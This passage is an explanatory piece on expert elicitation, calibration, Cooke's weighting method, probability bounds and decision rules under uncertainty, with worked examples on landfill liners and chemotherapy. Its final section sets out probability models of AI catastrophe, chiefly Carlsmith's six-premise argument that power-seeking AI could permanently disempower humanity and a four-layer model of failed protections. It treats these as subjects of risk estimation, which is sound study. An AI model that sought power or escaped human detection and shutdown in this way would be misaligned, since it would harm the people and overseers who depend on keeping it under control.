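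A footnote to Principle 6 defines an expert as someone with training and experience in the subject, access to relevant information, the ability to use it, and recognition from peers or from the people running the study. The definition does not require a record of accurate estimates.

The facility operators who missed the "blips" that made up 20 to 30 per cent of contaminant releases would probably have met this definition, since they ran the plant. If every blip was larger than the releases they had in mind, and their distribution was otherwise right, their 95th percentile was actually between the 67th and the 76th. A slightly wider range around normal operation would not have fixed this, because they had left out a whole type of event. Asking them what could cause a release ten times larger than usual might have helped. EPA's report does not give the size of the blips or explain how the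 operators made their estimates, so the case illustrates a possible error without showing how common it is.

### From percentiles to parameters

An assessor can turn a judgement into a distribution in six steps:

1. Define the quantity so precisely that a measurement could in principle settle its value.
2. Ask the expert for percentiles.
3. Choose a family of distributions that respects the quantity's bounds.
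4. Solve for the parameters that reproduce the stated percentiles.
5. Show the expert the resulting curve and what it implies.
6. Let the expert revise the percentiles, and repeat the calculation.

Mishra recommends asking experts for percentiles because these are easier for them to defend than parameters such as a standard deviation. Experts also do not have to estimate the absolute minimum and maximum that a triangular distribution needs.

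Suppose an assessor asks experts what fraction of landfill liners of a new type will leak within ten years. The assessor has to specify what counts as a leak and how the operator will use the landfill, because otherwise two experts who agree about the liners could give different answers. One expert gives a 5th percentile of 0.001 and a 95th percentile of 0.3, which means the expert sees a 5 per cent chance that the fraction is below 0.001 and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 0.3.

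Because the range covers more than two orders of magnitude, an assessor might try a lognormal. Let L and U be the two stated values. The 5th and 95th percentiles of a normal distribution are 1.645 standard deviations either side of its mean, so the logarithm of the fraction has

mean = (ln L + ln U)/2 = (−6.91 − 1.20)/2 = −4.06
standard deviation = (ln U − ln L)/3.29 = 5.70/3.29 = 1.73

The median is e^(−4.06), or 0.017. The mean is e^(−4.06 + 1.73²/2), or 0.078. But the curve puts about 1 per cent of its probability above 1, and the fraction of liners that leak cannot exceed 1. EPA found the same fault in a lognormal for an absorption coefficient. Here, the probability above 1 contributes 27 per cent of the mean, and truncating the curve at 1 would lower the mean to 0.057.

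A logit-normal distribution avoids the problem by treating the log-odds, ln[x/(1 − x)], as normal, which keeps x between 0 and 1. The same two formulas apply with log-odds in place of logarithms, and give a log-odds mean of −3.88 and standard deviation of 1.84. A beta distribution also stays between 0 and 1, but its parameters have no simple formula and require a numerical search, which gives a = 0.61 and b = 6.3.

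| Distribution | Median | Mean | 99th percentile | Chance above 0.5 | Chance above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.017 | 0.078 | 0.98 | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Logit-normal | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.60 | 1.8% | 0 |
| Beta | 0.052 | 0.088 | 0.45 | 0.5% | 0 |

All three curves match both of the expert's percentiles exactly, but this is not evidence for any of them, because a two-parameter family can usually be made to fit two percentiles. The bounds rule out the lognormal. The logit-normal and the beta are both possible, and the beta's median is more than twice the logit-normal's. The easiest way to choose between them is to ask the expert for the median as well. An answer near 0.02 would favour the logit-normal, and one near 0.05 would favour the beta.

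An example from Mishra's report shows the value of the extra percentiles. Donald Langmuir, an expert on a panel for the Yucca Mountain repository, gave five points on the cumulative curve for how strongly neptunium sticks to the sediments there. His minimum was 1 millilitre per gram, the 10th percentile 10, the median 40, the 95th percentile 100 and the maximum 1,000. A lognormal that matches the 10th and 95th percentiles has a median of 27 instead of 40. If the interviewer had asked for only those two percentiles, nobody would have noticed the mismatch. With all five points, the assessor can draw a curve through them without needing a formula.

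In step 5, the assessor translates the curve into statements the expert can accept or reject. The logit-normal for the liners implies about one chance in 57 that more than half of them will leak. An expert who finds that absurd should lower the 95th percentile or choose another shape. The assessor should keep both the original and revised answers. Mishra describes a formal procedure, drawing on guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that requires the record to separate what experts said from any later processing, such as smoothing.

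Under the same procedure, experts receive training in probability and common biases, give their judgements in private interviews and can revise them. For Yucca Mountain, each panel had five or six experts, who attended three workshops and a field trip before a one-day individual interview. EPA's *Guiding Principles* also recognises informal elicitation, which is much cheaper and includes brainstorming or an assessor's own estimate.

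EPA's later *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) describes good practice, though it is explicitly not official guidance or policy. It reports that EPA has used formal elicitation since the late 1970s, mainly in its air pollution programme. The good practices it lists include a clear definition of the problem, documentation, peer review and procedures to verify the judgements. Most of these help experts express their beliefs accurately and let others examine them, but only verification can show whether the beliefs are right.

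### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

About 90 per cent of a well-calibrated expert's 90 per cent intervals will contain the true value. Researchers test calibration by asking people for ranges on questions whose answers are known or soon will be.

In a 1969 study of how to train people to assess probabilities, Alpert and Raiffa looked at the range between each person's 25th and 75th percentiles, which should contain half of the true values. The ranges contained about a third, according to a passage quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025).

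McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90 per cent intervals typically contain the truth about 50 per cent of the time. They asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for intervals on questions about both the IT industry and the university, so each group was expert on only one topic. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident, because the experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower. In a second experiment, people wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices. Decision makers may make the same mistake when a distribution comes from an expert.

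*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* found that experts made better forecasts than the public early in the pandemic. Participants gave 75 per cent intervals for four outcomes, so a well-calibrated person would expect to capture three. The 93 experts captured 1.82 on average (46 per cent), and the 1,459 non-experts captured 0.49 (12 per cent). However, everyone was forecasting the same four outcomes of one pandemic, so a single surprise could have made most participants miss at once. The study is therefore better evidence about the difference between the groups than about how well experts forecast in general.

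The way the interviewer asks for an interval may affect how often it contains the truth. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, upper limit and best guess, and then said how confident they were that the interval contained the truth. With this procedure, 80 per cent intervals contained the truth 68 per cent of the time, which is still too low but much closer than in earlier studies. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar approach, in which the researchers convert each interval to a common 80 per cent level and show it to the participant, who can change it before scoring.

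Overconfidence about a small probability can lead to a serious underestimate of the expected number of leaks, even if the expert's median is right. Suppose the liner expert's range of 0.001 to 0.3 deserves only 50 per cent confidence instead of 90. The two numbers then become the 25th and 75th percentiles. Refitting the logit-normal leaves the median at 0.020 but raises the mean from 0.065 to 0.21.

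The evidence does not support widening every expert's range by a standard amount. Alpert and Raiffa warned that telling people to spread out their ranges was not enough, because the errors varied a lot between people and between questions. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 intervals at the 90 per cent level that professional experts had given in real studies, and found that the degree of overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions.

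Language models are also overconfident when researchers use them in place of experts. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), no model's 95 per cent intervals contained the truth more than 44 per cent of the time, and extra reasoning did not reliably help. The researchers could correct the intervals, typically by making them two to five times as wide, but calculating the correction required at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject.

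### Cooke's method

Since some experts are better calibrated than others, an assessor could test them and give the better ones more weight. The best-known way to do this is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Each expert estimates the quantities the assessor wants to know and also answers calibration questions from the same field. The assessor knows the answers to the calibration questions or will learn them, but the experts don't know them. In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016, when the actual number was 200.

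Experts usually give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each question. These divide the possible answers into four bins, and over many questions the true values should fall into them 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The method compares these expected shares, pᵢ, with the actual shares, sᵢ, over n questions:

R = 2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

R is zero if the shares match and grows as they diverge. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get an R at least this large by chance. The assessor reads this probability from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

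Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first, the true values fall into the four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, which gives an R of 0.89 and an accuracy score of 0.83. For the second, the counts are 2, 3, 2 and 3, so half the true values fall outside the 90 per cent intervals. R is then 10.6 and the score is 0.014.

The method multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions, so an expert cannot do well just by giving very wide ranges. It weights each expert in proportion to the product, and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off. If the two experts in the example were equally informative and both passed the cut-off, the first would get 98 per cent of the weight.

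Few experts score well. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies carried out since 2006, on subjects from volcanoes to antibiotic resistance. Only 133 of the 516 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, a level that 95 per cent of perfectly calibrated experts would reach. But most panels had at least one who did, so there was usually someone whose judgement could be given more weight.

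Researchers compared the performance weights with equal weights on questions not used to set the performance weights. With ten calibration questions, they set the weights using eight, tested the combined distribution on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that the performance weights got a better combined score in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, and the performance weights scored better in 42.

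The improvement came from narrower distributions. The average accuracy score on the test questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated source would average, so performance weighting gives more precise answers with little loss of calibration. This is an advantage if the decision depends on a central estimate, but an assessor could reasonably prefer equal weights if it depends on the upper tail, where a range that is too narrow does the most harm.

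For point estimates, combining the experts' whole distributions mattered more than how the experts were weighted. The typical error from averaging the experts' medians was 1.46 times the error from taking the median of an equally weighted combination of their distributions, and 1.65 times the error from taking the median of a performance-weighted combination. On the *Salmonella* question, the 48 experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to the true value of 200.

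Researchers disagree about how useful it is to test experts. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that calibration varied less between experts than between questions, and concluded that screening experts with test questions may gain little. Cooke and his co-authors tested whether the differences between experts could be pure luck by shuffling the answers at random among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If skill did not matter, a real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The two findings are compatible, because experts can differ in skill even if the choice of question matters more. But a panel's weights then depend heavily on which questions the assessor picks, and ten questions is a small sample.

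### Averaging several experts

An assessor with several experts and no calibration questions still has to combine their answers or report them separately. Suppose one expert puts the probability that a liner leaks at 0.001 and another puts it at 0.1. The arithmetic mean is

(0.001 + 0.1)/2 = 0.0505

and the geometric mean is

√(0.001 × 0.1) = 0.01

The geometric mean needs a small correction. The geometric mean for the probability of no leak is √(0.999 × 0.9) = 0.948, so the probabilities of a leak and no leak add up to 0.958 instead of 1. Dividing the leak probability by that total gives 0.0104. If a leak would cost $10 million, the expected loss is about $505,000 with the arithmetic mean and $104,000 with the corrected geometric mean.

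The arithmetic mean is the right answer if the assessor thinks that one of the two experts is correct but has no idea which. A high estimate keeps its influence however low the other is. The geometric mean uses the ratio between the estimates, here a factor of 100, and takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. This gives a very low estimate much more influence, and a single estimate of zero makes the result zero. An advantage of the geometric mean is that the assessor gets the same answer whether they update on new evidence before or after averaging, which is not generally true of the arithmetic mean.

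When experts give whole distributions, arithmetic averaging keeps probability in every region that any of them considers likely, while geometric averaging concentrates it where they agree. Cooke's method uses arithmetic averages, with or without performance weights. Arithmetic averaging is usually safer for a rare and damaging event, because one well-informed expert may know of a danger that the others have missed. But one badly informed expert can also dominate the result, so the assessor should report the individual estimates as well.

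People often average the experts' percentiles instead, because it is easier. Cooke and colleagues illustrate the problem this can cause with two experts whose 90 per cent intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging their percentiles gives an interval of 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely and which is as narrow as either expert's own. An arithmetic average of the two distributions would preserve the disagreement by putting half the probability near each expert's interval. Averaged percentiles failed a calibration test at the 5 per cent level in 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined.

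### Checks that need observed outcomes

An assessor can do many of these checks without observed data, such as confirming that a curve stays within its bounds, comparing it with a third percentile, trying another family or averaging rule, and asking the expert about its implications. These checks can reveal that a distribution misrepresents what the expert believes or that the result depends on an arbitrary choice, but a distribution can pass all of them even if the expert is confidently wrong.

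Hit rates, Cooke's weights and correction factors for overconfidence all require questions whose answers somebody can observe. These questions need not be about the target quantity, and rarely can be. Colson and Cooke point out that assessors consult experts because they lack observations of that quantity, which is why they tested the weights on calibration questions. For the liners, the assessor could ask about leak rates of older types, using records the experts have not seen. An expert who does well has shown some skill at estimating leak rates, but the assessor still has to assume, as with surrogate data, that the old and new types are similar enough for this skill to carry over. Suitable questions are much harder to find for an event without close precedents, such as an AI catastrophe.

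For some quantities, outcomes can eventually be observed. If 20 of the new liners last ten years without a leak, and they fail independently, the assessor can update the beta distribution by adding 20 to b, as in the example of accident-free runs, which lowers its mean from 0.088 to 0.023. Until then, the estimate depends on the expert's two percentiles and the assessor's choice of a beta distribution.

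## Leaving the distribution open: bounds and scenarios

The liner expert stated two percentiles, and the assessor had to supply the shape of the curve between and beyond them. Ferson and colleagues argue that the assessor can leave the shape unspecified. They replace the single cumulative curve with a pair of curves, called probability bounds, that the true curve must lie between. A model that takes such bounds as inputs gives bounds on its result.

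If we know only the minimum and maximum of a quantity, the bounds on its cumulative curve form a rectangular box. The curve is 0 below the minimum, reaches 1 by the maximum, and can take any path in between that never falls. The uniform distribution is the diagonal of the box. Another possible path jumps from 0 to 1 at the minimum, which would mean that the quantity always equals its minimum.

### Tightening the box

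Any further knowledge, such as the mean, rules out some of the possible distributions. For example, *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) uses a model of disease in imported livestock in which an outbreak costs at least 5 million, at most 20 million and 10 million on average. These three figures limit how probable a cost of 7.5 million or less can be.

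Probability below the mean has to be balanced by probability above it, as on a seesaw. To fit in as much as possible at or below a value x, we put all of it exactly at x, where it pulls the mean down least, and the rest at the maximum, where it pulls the mean up most. If p is the probability at x, then

p × x + (1 − p) × max = mean

p = (max − mean)/(max − x)

For 7.5 million, p is 10/12.5, or 0.8. The probability could also be zero, because every outbreak might cost exactly 10 million. The same argument in reverse shows that, above the mean, the cumulative curve must be at least (x − mean)/(x − min). At 15 million this lower bound is 0.5, so the chance of a higher cost is at most 50 per cent. If only the range were known, that chance could be as high as 100 per cent.

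These bounds are the tightest possible at each value of x, but some of the curves that fit between them have the wrong mean. A distribution that followed the upper curve would have a mean of 5.9 million, and one that followed the lower curve, 15.5 million. An assessor who passes only the two curves to the next calculation loses some of the information used to derive them.

A known percentile fixes one point that the curve must pass through. For the landfill liners, the expert's 5th percentile was 0.001 and the 95th was 0.3, and the fraction that leak must lie between 0 and 1. The mean is lowest if each part of the probability sits at the bottom of its range, and highest if it sits at the top:

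lowest mean = 0.05 × 0 + 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.016
highest mean = 0.05 × 0.001 + 0.90 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.32

The percentiles alone allow a twentyfold range of means, so the choice of distribution can matter more than the logit-normal and beta curves suggested, with their means of 0.065 and 0.088. If the expert also gives a median of 0.02, the range narrows to between 0.024 and 0.19.

Even with a best guess and limits, the mean can vary widely. For example, suppose the fraction of a chemical that passes through the skin has a best guess of 0.05 and limits of 0 and 1. If the distribution has a single peak at 0.05, its mean can be anything from 0.025 to 0.525. The uniform, triangular and PERT distributions have means of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20, all within this range.

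Sometimes the assessor has good reason to choose a family of distributions but doesn't know the exact parameters. Ferson and colleagues give the example of a lognormal with a mean between 0.5 and 0.6 and a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.1. They draw the four lognormals that combine the extreme values of each parameter and use the outermost curves as bounds. The 95th percentile then lies between 0.59 and 0.78. The parameter ranges can come from confidence intervals. Some analysts instead assign distributions to the parameters, but then they have to justify those distributions' shapes too.

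For a small sample from an unknown family of distributions, Ferson and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to draw a band around the cumulative distribution of the data. Their example is the six observations from 0.2 to 0.8 that we tested against a uniform distribution earlier. The critical value was 0.519, so the band extends 0.519 above and below the data's cumulative distribution, within the limits of 0 and 1. At 0.9 that distribution has reached 1 and the lower edge of the band is at 0.48. The chance of a value above 0.9 could therefore be anything from 0 to 52 per cent, whereas the three shapes that passed the test gave between 2 and 19 per cent. The band encloses the whole true curve in 95 per cent of samples. If a model has four inputs with independent samples, all four bands enclose their true curves only 81 per cent of the time.

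### Calculating with intervals and bounds

When the inputs are bare ranges, the calculation is interval arithmetic. To add two intervals, we add the lower ends and add the upper ends. To subtract, we take the upper end of the second interval from the lower end of the first, and the lower end from the upper. For positive quantities, we multiply lower by lower and upper by upper. The product in Ferson's mailing-list poll, with A between 0.2 and 0.4 and B between 0.3 and 0.5, is

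[0.2 × 0.3, 0.4 × 0.5] = [0.06, 0.2]

Most of the 55 respondents gave this answer. It leaves the chance that the product exceeds 0.18 completely open. If A is always 0.4 and B always 0.5, the chance is 1, and if both are always at their minimum, it is 0. The 2.6 per cent that follows from independent uniform distributions is the share of the rectangle of possible pairs in which A is above 0.36 and B is above 0.18/A:

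[0.02 − 0.18 × ln(0.40/0.36)]/0.04 = 0.026

The informal poll shows that practising analysts disagreed about one of the simplest problems in their field, but it cannot establish which answer is right.

Bounds can also be calculated when some inputs have only a known range and others have a well-known distribution. Another of Ferson's problems multiplies a number between 0.2 and 0.3 by a lognormal quantity with a median of 5 and a standard deviation one-fifth of its mean. In Ferson's Monte Carlo run, which gave the multiplier a uniform distribution, the product was below 1 about 15 per cent of the time. The probability of a product below 1 is 50 per cent if the multiplier is always 0.2 and 2 per cent if it is always 0.3.

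To combine two sets of bounds, a computer cuts each into slices of equal probability. Suppose a company faces two repair bills, each between 0 and 20 million with a median of 10 million. Each bill has two slices, 0 to 10 million and 10 to 20 million, each with probability ½. If the bills are independent, each of the four pairs of slices has probability ¼. Adding the intervals gives a total of 0 to 20 million for the low pair, 10 to 30 million for the two mixed pairs and 20 to 40 million for the high pair. Only the high pair can exceed 30 million, so the probability that the total does so is between 0 and 25 per cent. Real calculations use many more slices but follow the same steps.

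Ferson and colleagues demonstrate the method on the sum of four independent quantities:

- a lognormal with the ranges for the mean and standard deviation given above
- a quantity between 0 and 0.4 with a single peak at 0.3
- the quantity with six observations
- a quantity known to be uniform between 0 and 1.

The mean of the sum lies between 1.4 and 2.3, and the sum itself is never below about 0.5 or above about 3. Extreme sums could be much more frequent than with maximum-entropy inputs. The analysis still left surprisingly little uncertainty in the result, given how loose the inputs were. Most of that uncertainty comes from the mean of the sampled quantity, which accounts for about 0.7 of a total uncertainty of about 1.0. More observations of that quantity would therefore narrow the result far more than better estimates of the others.

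These bounds are described as guaranteed to enclose the true answer if the model is right and the input bounds enclose the true inputs. They may be wider than necessary if a quantity appears twice in a formula. For a number X between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic gives X − X a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

### When the dependence is unknown

Monte Carlo software usually treats inputs as independent unless the analyst specifies otherwise. For the two repair bills, that assumption halves the upper bound on the chance of a total above 30 million. If the same storm could cause both bills, the high slices might always occur together, and that chance could be as high as 50 per cent.

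The underlying rule is due to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For two events E and F whose relationship is unknown,

max(0, P(E) + P(F) − 1) ≤ P(E and F) ≤ min(P(E), P(F))

If two safety barriers each fail one time in ten, both fail between 0 and 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 per cent of the time.

Trying different correlations can miss part of the range that this calculation finds. Ferson multiplies two lognormal quantities with medians of 2 and 5 and asks how often the product exceeds 14. The answer is 6.5 per cent if they are independent, and about 13 per cent if they always rise and fall together. With no assumption about dependence, it is anywhere from 0 to 25 per cent. Perfect correlation does not give the highest probability, because it pairs the highest values with each other, which produces a few products far above 14. Pairing very high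 values of one quantity with moderately high values of the other puts more products just above 14.

In the 1990s, analysts could assume that inputs were independent or assume nothing about their dependence, but they had no general way to use partial knowledge of a correlation. Iskandar's method lets them specify the dependence for some inputs and leave it open for others. The method requires a lot of computing. With 20 bounded inputs and five slices for each, there are about 95 trillion combinations. The computer has to find the model's highest and lowest results within each one, unless the analyst uses only a sample of them.

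### Scenarios

According to EPA's report, participants in the 1998 New York workshop recommended a simpler approach, scenario analysis, as an alternative or a supplement when an input "cannot reasonably be assigned a probability distribution", or when the tail of an important input is hard to estimate. The assessor runs the model separately with, for example, two or three different upper limits and reports each result without giving it a probability. One expert thought that forcing a distribution onto such an input could lose valuable information.

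Several experts wanted to treat unusual behaviour in the same way. They saw no justification for including children who habitually eat soil in the distribution for all children. They also suggested separate runs for the "blips" in contaminant releases that the facility operators had missed. A separate run shows the decision maker what happens when a blip occurs, even if nobody can estimate how often that is.

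One participant objected that discussing scenarios avoided the question of what to do with data from the wrong population. Others answered that if the scenarios lead to different conclusions, somebody has to collect more data. Scenarios therefore help analysts find out whether the missing distribution matters, as well as manage without it.

Three scenarios might all miss the combination of inputs that causes trouble, and running every combination of ten inputs with three versions each would take 59,049 runs. Bounds cover every combination at once, but they don't show which assumptions lead to which result.

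Some assessors use both Monte Carlo simulation and probability bounds. In *Estimating and Presenting Uncertainties in Empirical Data and Modeling Results*, Moore describes using each method to calculate the PCB intake of mink along the Housatonic River in New England. Using data from 27 fish, the simulation set the average concentration at a single cautious figure, 59 milligrams per kilogram, while the bounds allowed a range of 43 to 59. Where PCB levels too low for the laboratory to detect substantially affected an average, the simulation used a uniform distribution and the bounds used only the range. Moore also ran two scenarios, one for mink that feed only in the contaminated area and one for mink that spend a tenth of their foraging time there. Evidence from outside the model then reduced the uncertainty. Surveys found few if any resident mink in contaminated areas, and in a feeding study,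 survival of young mink fell by 20 per cent when only about 1 per cent of the diet was contaminated fish.

### Width and hard limits

Critics of probability bounds complain that the results are often too wide to be useful. Iskandar's livestock model estimates the expected loss if inspectors test ten animals from an imported herd. An ordinary simulation with independent inputs gave a median of 1.4 million. With bounds on the infection rate and the outbreak cost, the median could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.9 million, and the chance of a loss above 3 million was between 0 and 48 per cent. Making no assumption about how these two inputs relate to the accuracy of the test raised that upper limit only to 53 per cent. Most of the width therefore came from not knowing the input distributions rather than from not knowing the dependence between inputs.

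A wide range of results can still settle a decision. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, compares standard care for the side effects of chemotherapy with a drug that reduces them. The available evidence supports twelve sets of input distributions, and the drug is better under some of them and standard care under others. Iskandar then calculates the value per patient of resolving all the uncertainty before choosing. This value is £329 under one reference set, but ranges from £84 to £514 across all the sets and their mixtures. Resolving the uncertainty would therefore be worthwhile under every distribution in the range if it cost £50 per patient, and under none if it cost £800. At £250, it would be worthwhile under the reference set but not under some of the other distributions that the evidence supports.

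Likewise, in a clean-up, the regulator does not need to know the distribution if even the upper bound on the 95th percentile of dose is harmless. This is why some of the New York experts were content with bounding estimates for a first pass. The complaint that bounds are too wide is strongest when they include both harmless and dangerous results and nobody can collect more data.

A related criticism is that bounds treat every curve between them alike, including ones that nobody believes. The upper bound for the outbreak cost comes from distributions in which many outbreaks cost exactly 20 million. An assessor who finds this absurd can narrow the bounds by adding a constraint, such as a single peak. But an assessor who merely thinks that moderate costs are more likely than extreme ones, without being sure of it, cannot express that belief. Ferson accepts this loss, arguing that a public health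 risk analysis should calculate frequencies in the world and not one analyst's beliefs, which belong in separate "what-if" runs. Ferson concedes that most probability theorists reject this view of probability, and someone who agrees with them will think that bounds discard useful information.

The ends of the range are judgements, and bounds built on a range depend entirely on them. In Iskandar's livestock model, the range for the infection rate spans the average values explored in an earlier article, and the median is an assumption, added because the bounds would otherwise have been too uninformative to use. Ferson and colleagues admit that they did not know how sensitive the tails of a result are to the choice of minimum and maximum. They recommend giving the ends as intervals too when the ends come from data, which is more honest but widens the result further.

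A uniform distribution relies on the same minimum and maximum as bounds do, so a wrong maximum damages both methods. The only advantage of bounds here is that they need no assumption about how likely the values in between are.

### Choosing between options

A decision maker with a single distribution can pick the option with the best expected result. Bounds instead give each option a range of expected results, and these ranges may overlap. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), which studies forecasters who report a set of probabilities, notes that the set alone can leave the decision maker unable to choose.

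Take again the disaster that would cost $1 billion and has an annual probability between one in a million and one in a hundred. Suppose that a full safety measure costs $6 million a year and prevents it, and a partial measure costs $3.5 million and halves its probability. The expected yearly costs, in millions of dollars, are:

| Option | At the lowest probability | At the highest probability | Largest regret |
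|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.001 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Partial measure | 3.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Full measure | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

An option's regret is its expected cost minus that of the best option at the same probability. At the highest probability, doing nothing has a regret of 4.0, because its expected cost is 10.0 and that of the full measure is 6.0.

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares six. Three well-known rules each select a different option here:

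- Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin) compares the worst expected results and selects the full measure.
- Γ-maximax compares the best expected results and selects doing nothing.
- Minimax regret looks for the smallest maximum regret and selects the partial measure.

Maximin and minimax regret give the same choice only in special cases, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), though people sometimes confuse the two rules. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) points out that when a single distribution is known, for example, both rules choose the option with the best expected result.

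Other rules only remove options. Maximality removes an option if one particular alternative is better at every probability in the range. It removes nothing here, because the full measure beats the partial one only at annual probabilities above 0.005, and doing nothing beats the partial one only below 0.007. E-admissibility keeps only options that are best for at least one probability. At every probability, either the full measure or doing nothing is cheaper than the partial measure, so E-admissibility excludes the option that minimax regret selects. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) gives separate logical foundations for maximality and E-admissibility and calls them fundamentally different, although they too agree when there is only one distribution. A cautious person might still want the partial measure as a hedge, but no evidence about the disaster can confirm or refute that preference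 about risk.

In the chemotherapy paper, Iskandar advises fixing the rule before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the rule that gives the answer they want. Γ-maximin suits a regulator who needs a conclusion that holds under every distribution the evidence allows, but it can be too cautious if those distributions include extreme possibilities.

Γ-maximin depends heavily on the end of the range that is hardest to justify. If the assessor lowered the highest probability of the disaster from one in 100 to one in 200, the worst expected cost of doing nothing would fall to $5 million, compared with $6 million for either measure. Γ-maximin would then switch from the full measure to doing nothing, which minimax regret would also select.

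## What stands behind the inputs to AI catastrophe models

The last example started from a range for the disaster's annual probability. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to set such a range, but regulators have begun to ask for numbers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model their risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define the term. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that there is no consensus on what those methods are. They held a workshop with 22 experts and describe most work on catastrophic AI risk as qualitative, with few ways to assign a probability to a scenario.

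Several models do contain numbers, and their authors usually explain where they got them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote an early model of this kind at the foundation Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the argument that AI could permanently take power from humanity into six premises about the period up to 2070. Each premise is given a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

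| Premise | Probability | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at some tasks that confer power | 65% | Forecasts by colleagues, experts and Carlsmith |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Planning helps with many useful tasks |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | Objectives are hard to control, but testing and limits on a system may help |
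| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Some developers will be careless, but there will be warnings |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | $1 trillion of damage is still far from a total loss of power |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Little analysis, as Carlsmith admits |

The overall probability is the product:

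0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

Carlsmith rounds this to 5 per cent and would add a point or two for scenarios that do not fit every premise. All six inputs are one person's degrees of belief, and Carlsmith calls them subjective and unstable. The central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on Carlsmith's mood and the considerations in mind that day. The total ranged from about 1 per cent with low values for every premise to about 40 per cent with high values.

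As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent. The agreement with his original estimate is weak evidence, because he supplied both sets of numbers and tried to keep them consistent. He also warns that he discussed these questions mostly with people already worried about AI.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 per cent without publishing new values for the premises. Many different changes would produce a total of 10 per cent, such as raising both of the 40 per cent premises to 56 per cent, so a reader who wants to dispute the revision cannot tell which judgement changed.

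### Putting distributions on the premises

An analyst can replace each of the six numbers with a distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation. Carlsmith tried a rough version, which gave a somewhat narrower range than 1 to 40 per cent but missed some of the correlations between premises.

A small example shows why those correlations matter. Suppose the analyst keeps four premises fixed and gives premises 3 and 5 each an equal chance of being 10 or 70 per cent, so that both still average 40 per cent. If the two are independent, the overall risk is equally likely to be 0.3, 2.2, 2.2 or 15.7 per cent. The mean is still 5.1 per cent, but three of the four values are less than half of that, so the analyst could truthfully report either a 5 per cent risk or a 75 per cent chance that the risk is under 3 per cent.

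If the two premises are high or low together, the only possible totals are 0.3 and 15.7 per cent, and the mean rises to 8.0 per cent. Premises 3 and 5 could well be linked in this way, because if it is very hard to build AI that does not seek power, it may also be hard to stop a power-seeking AI once it is in use.

The same problem arises when the distributions come from a survey. Suppose one respondent gives each of six premises 20 per cent and another gives each 90 per cent. Multiplying each respondent's answers together gives totals of 0.006 per cent and 53 per cent, which average 27 per cent. If the computer instead picks one of the two answers at random for each premise separately, the average total is 0.55⁶, or 2.8 per cent. This second method assumes that a respondent's answer on one premise is unrelated to their answers on the others. Both calculations use the same answers, so the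 roughly tenfold difference comes entirely from how the analyst combines them.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne present a related model in which catastrophe occurs only if four layers of protection all fail. AI might never become powerful enough, people might ban it, its goals might be harmless, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that someone with no view about the layers should give catastrophe a higher probability than it first seems, because of how the layers are related.

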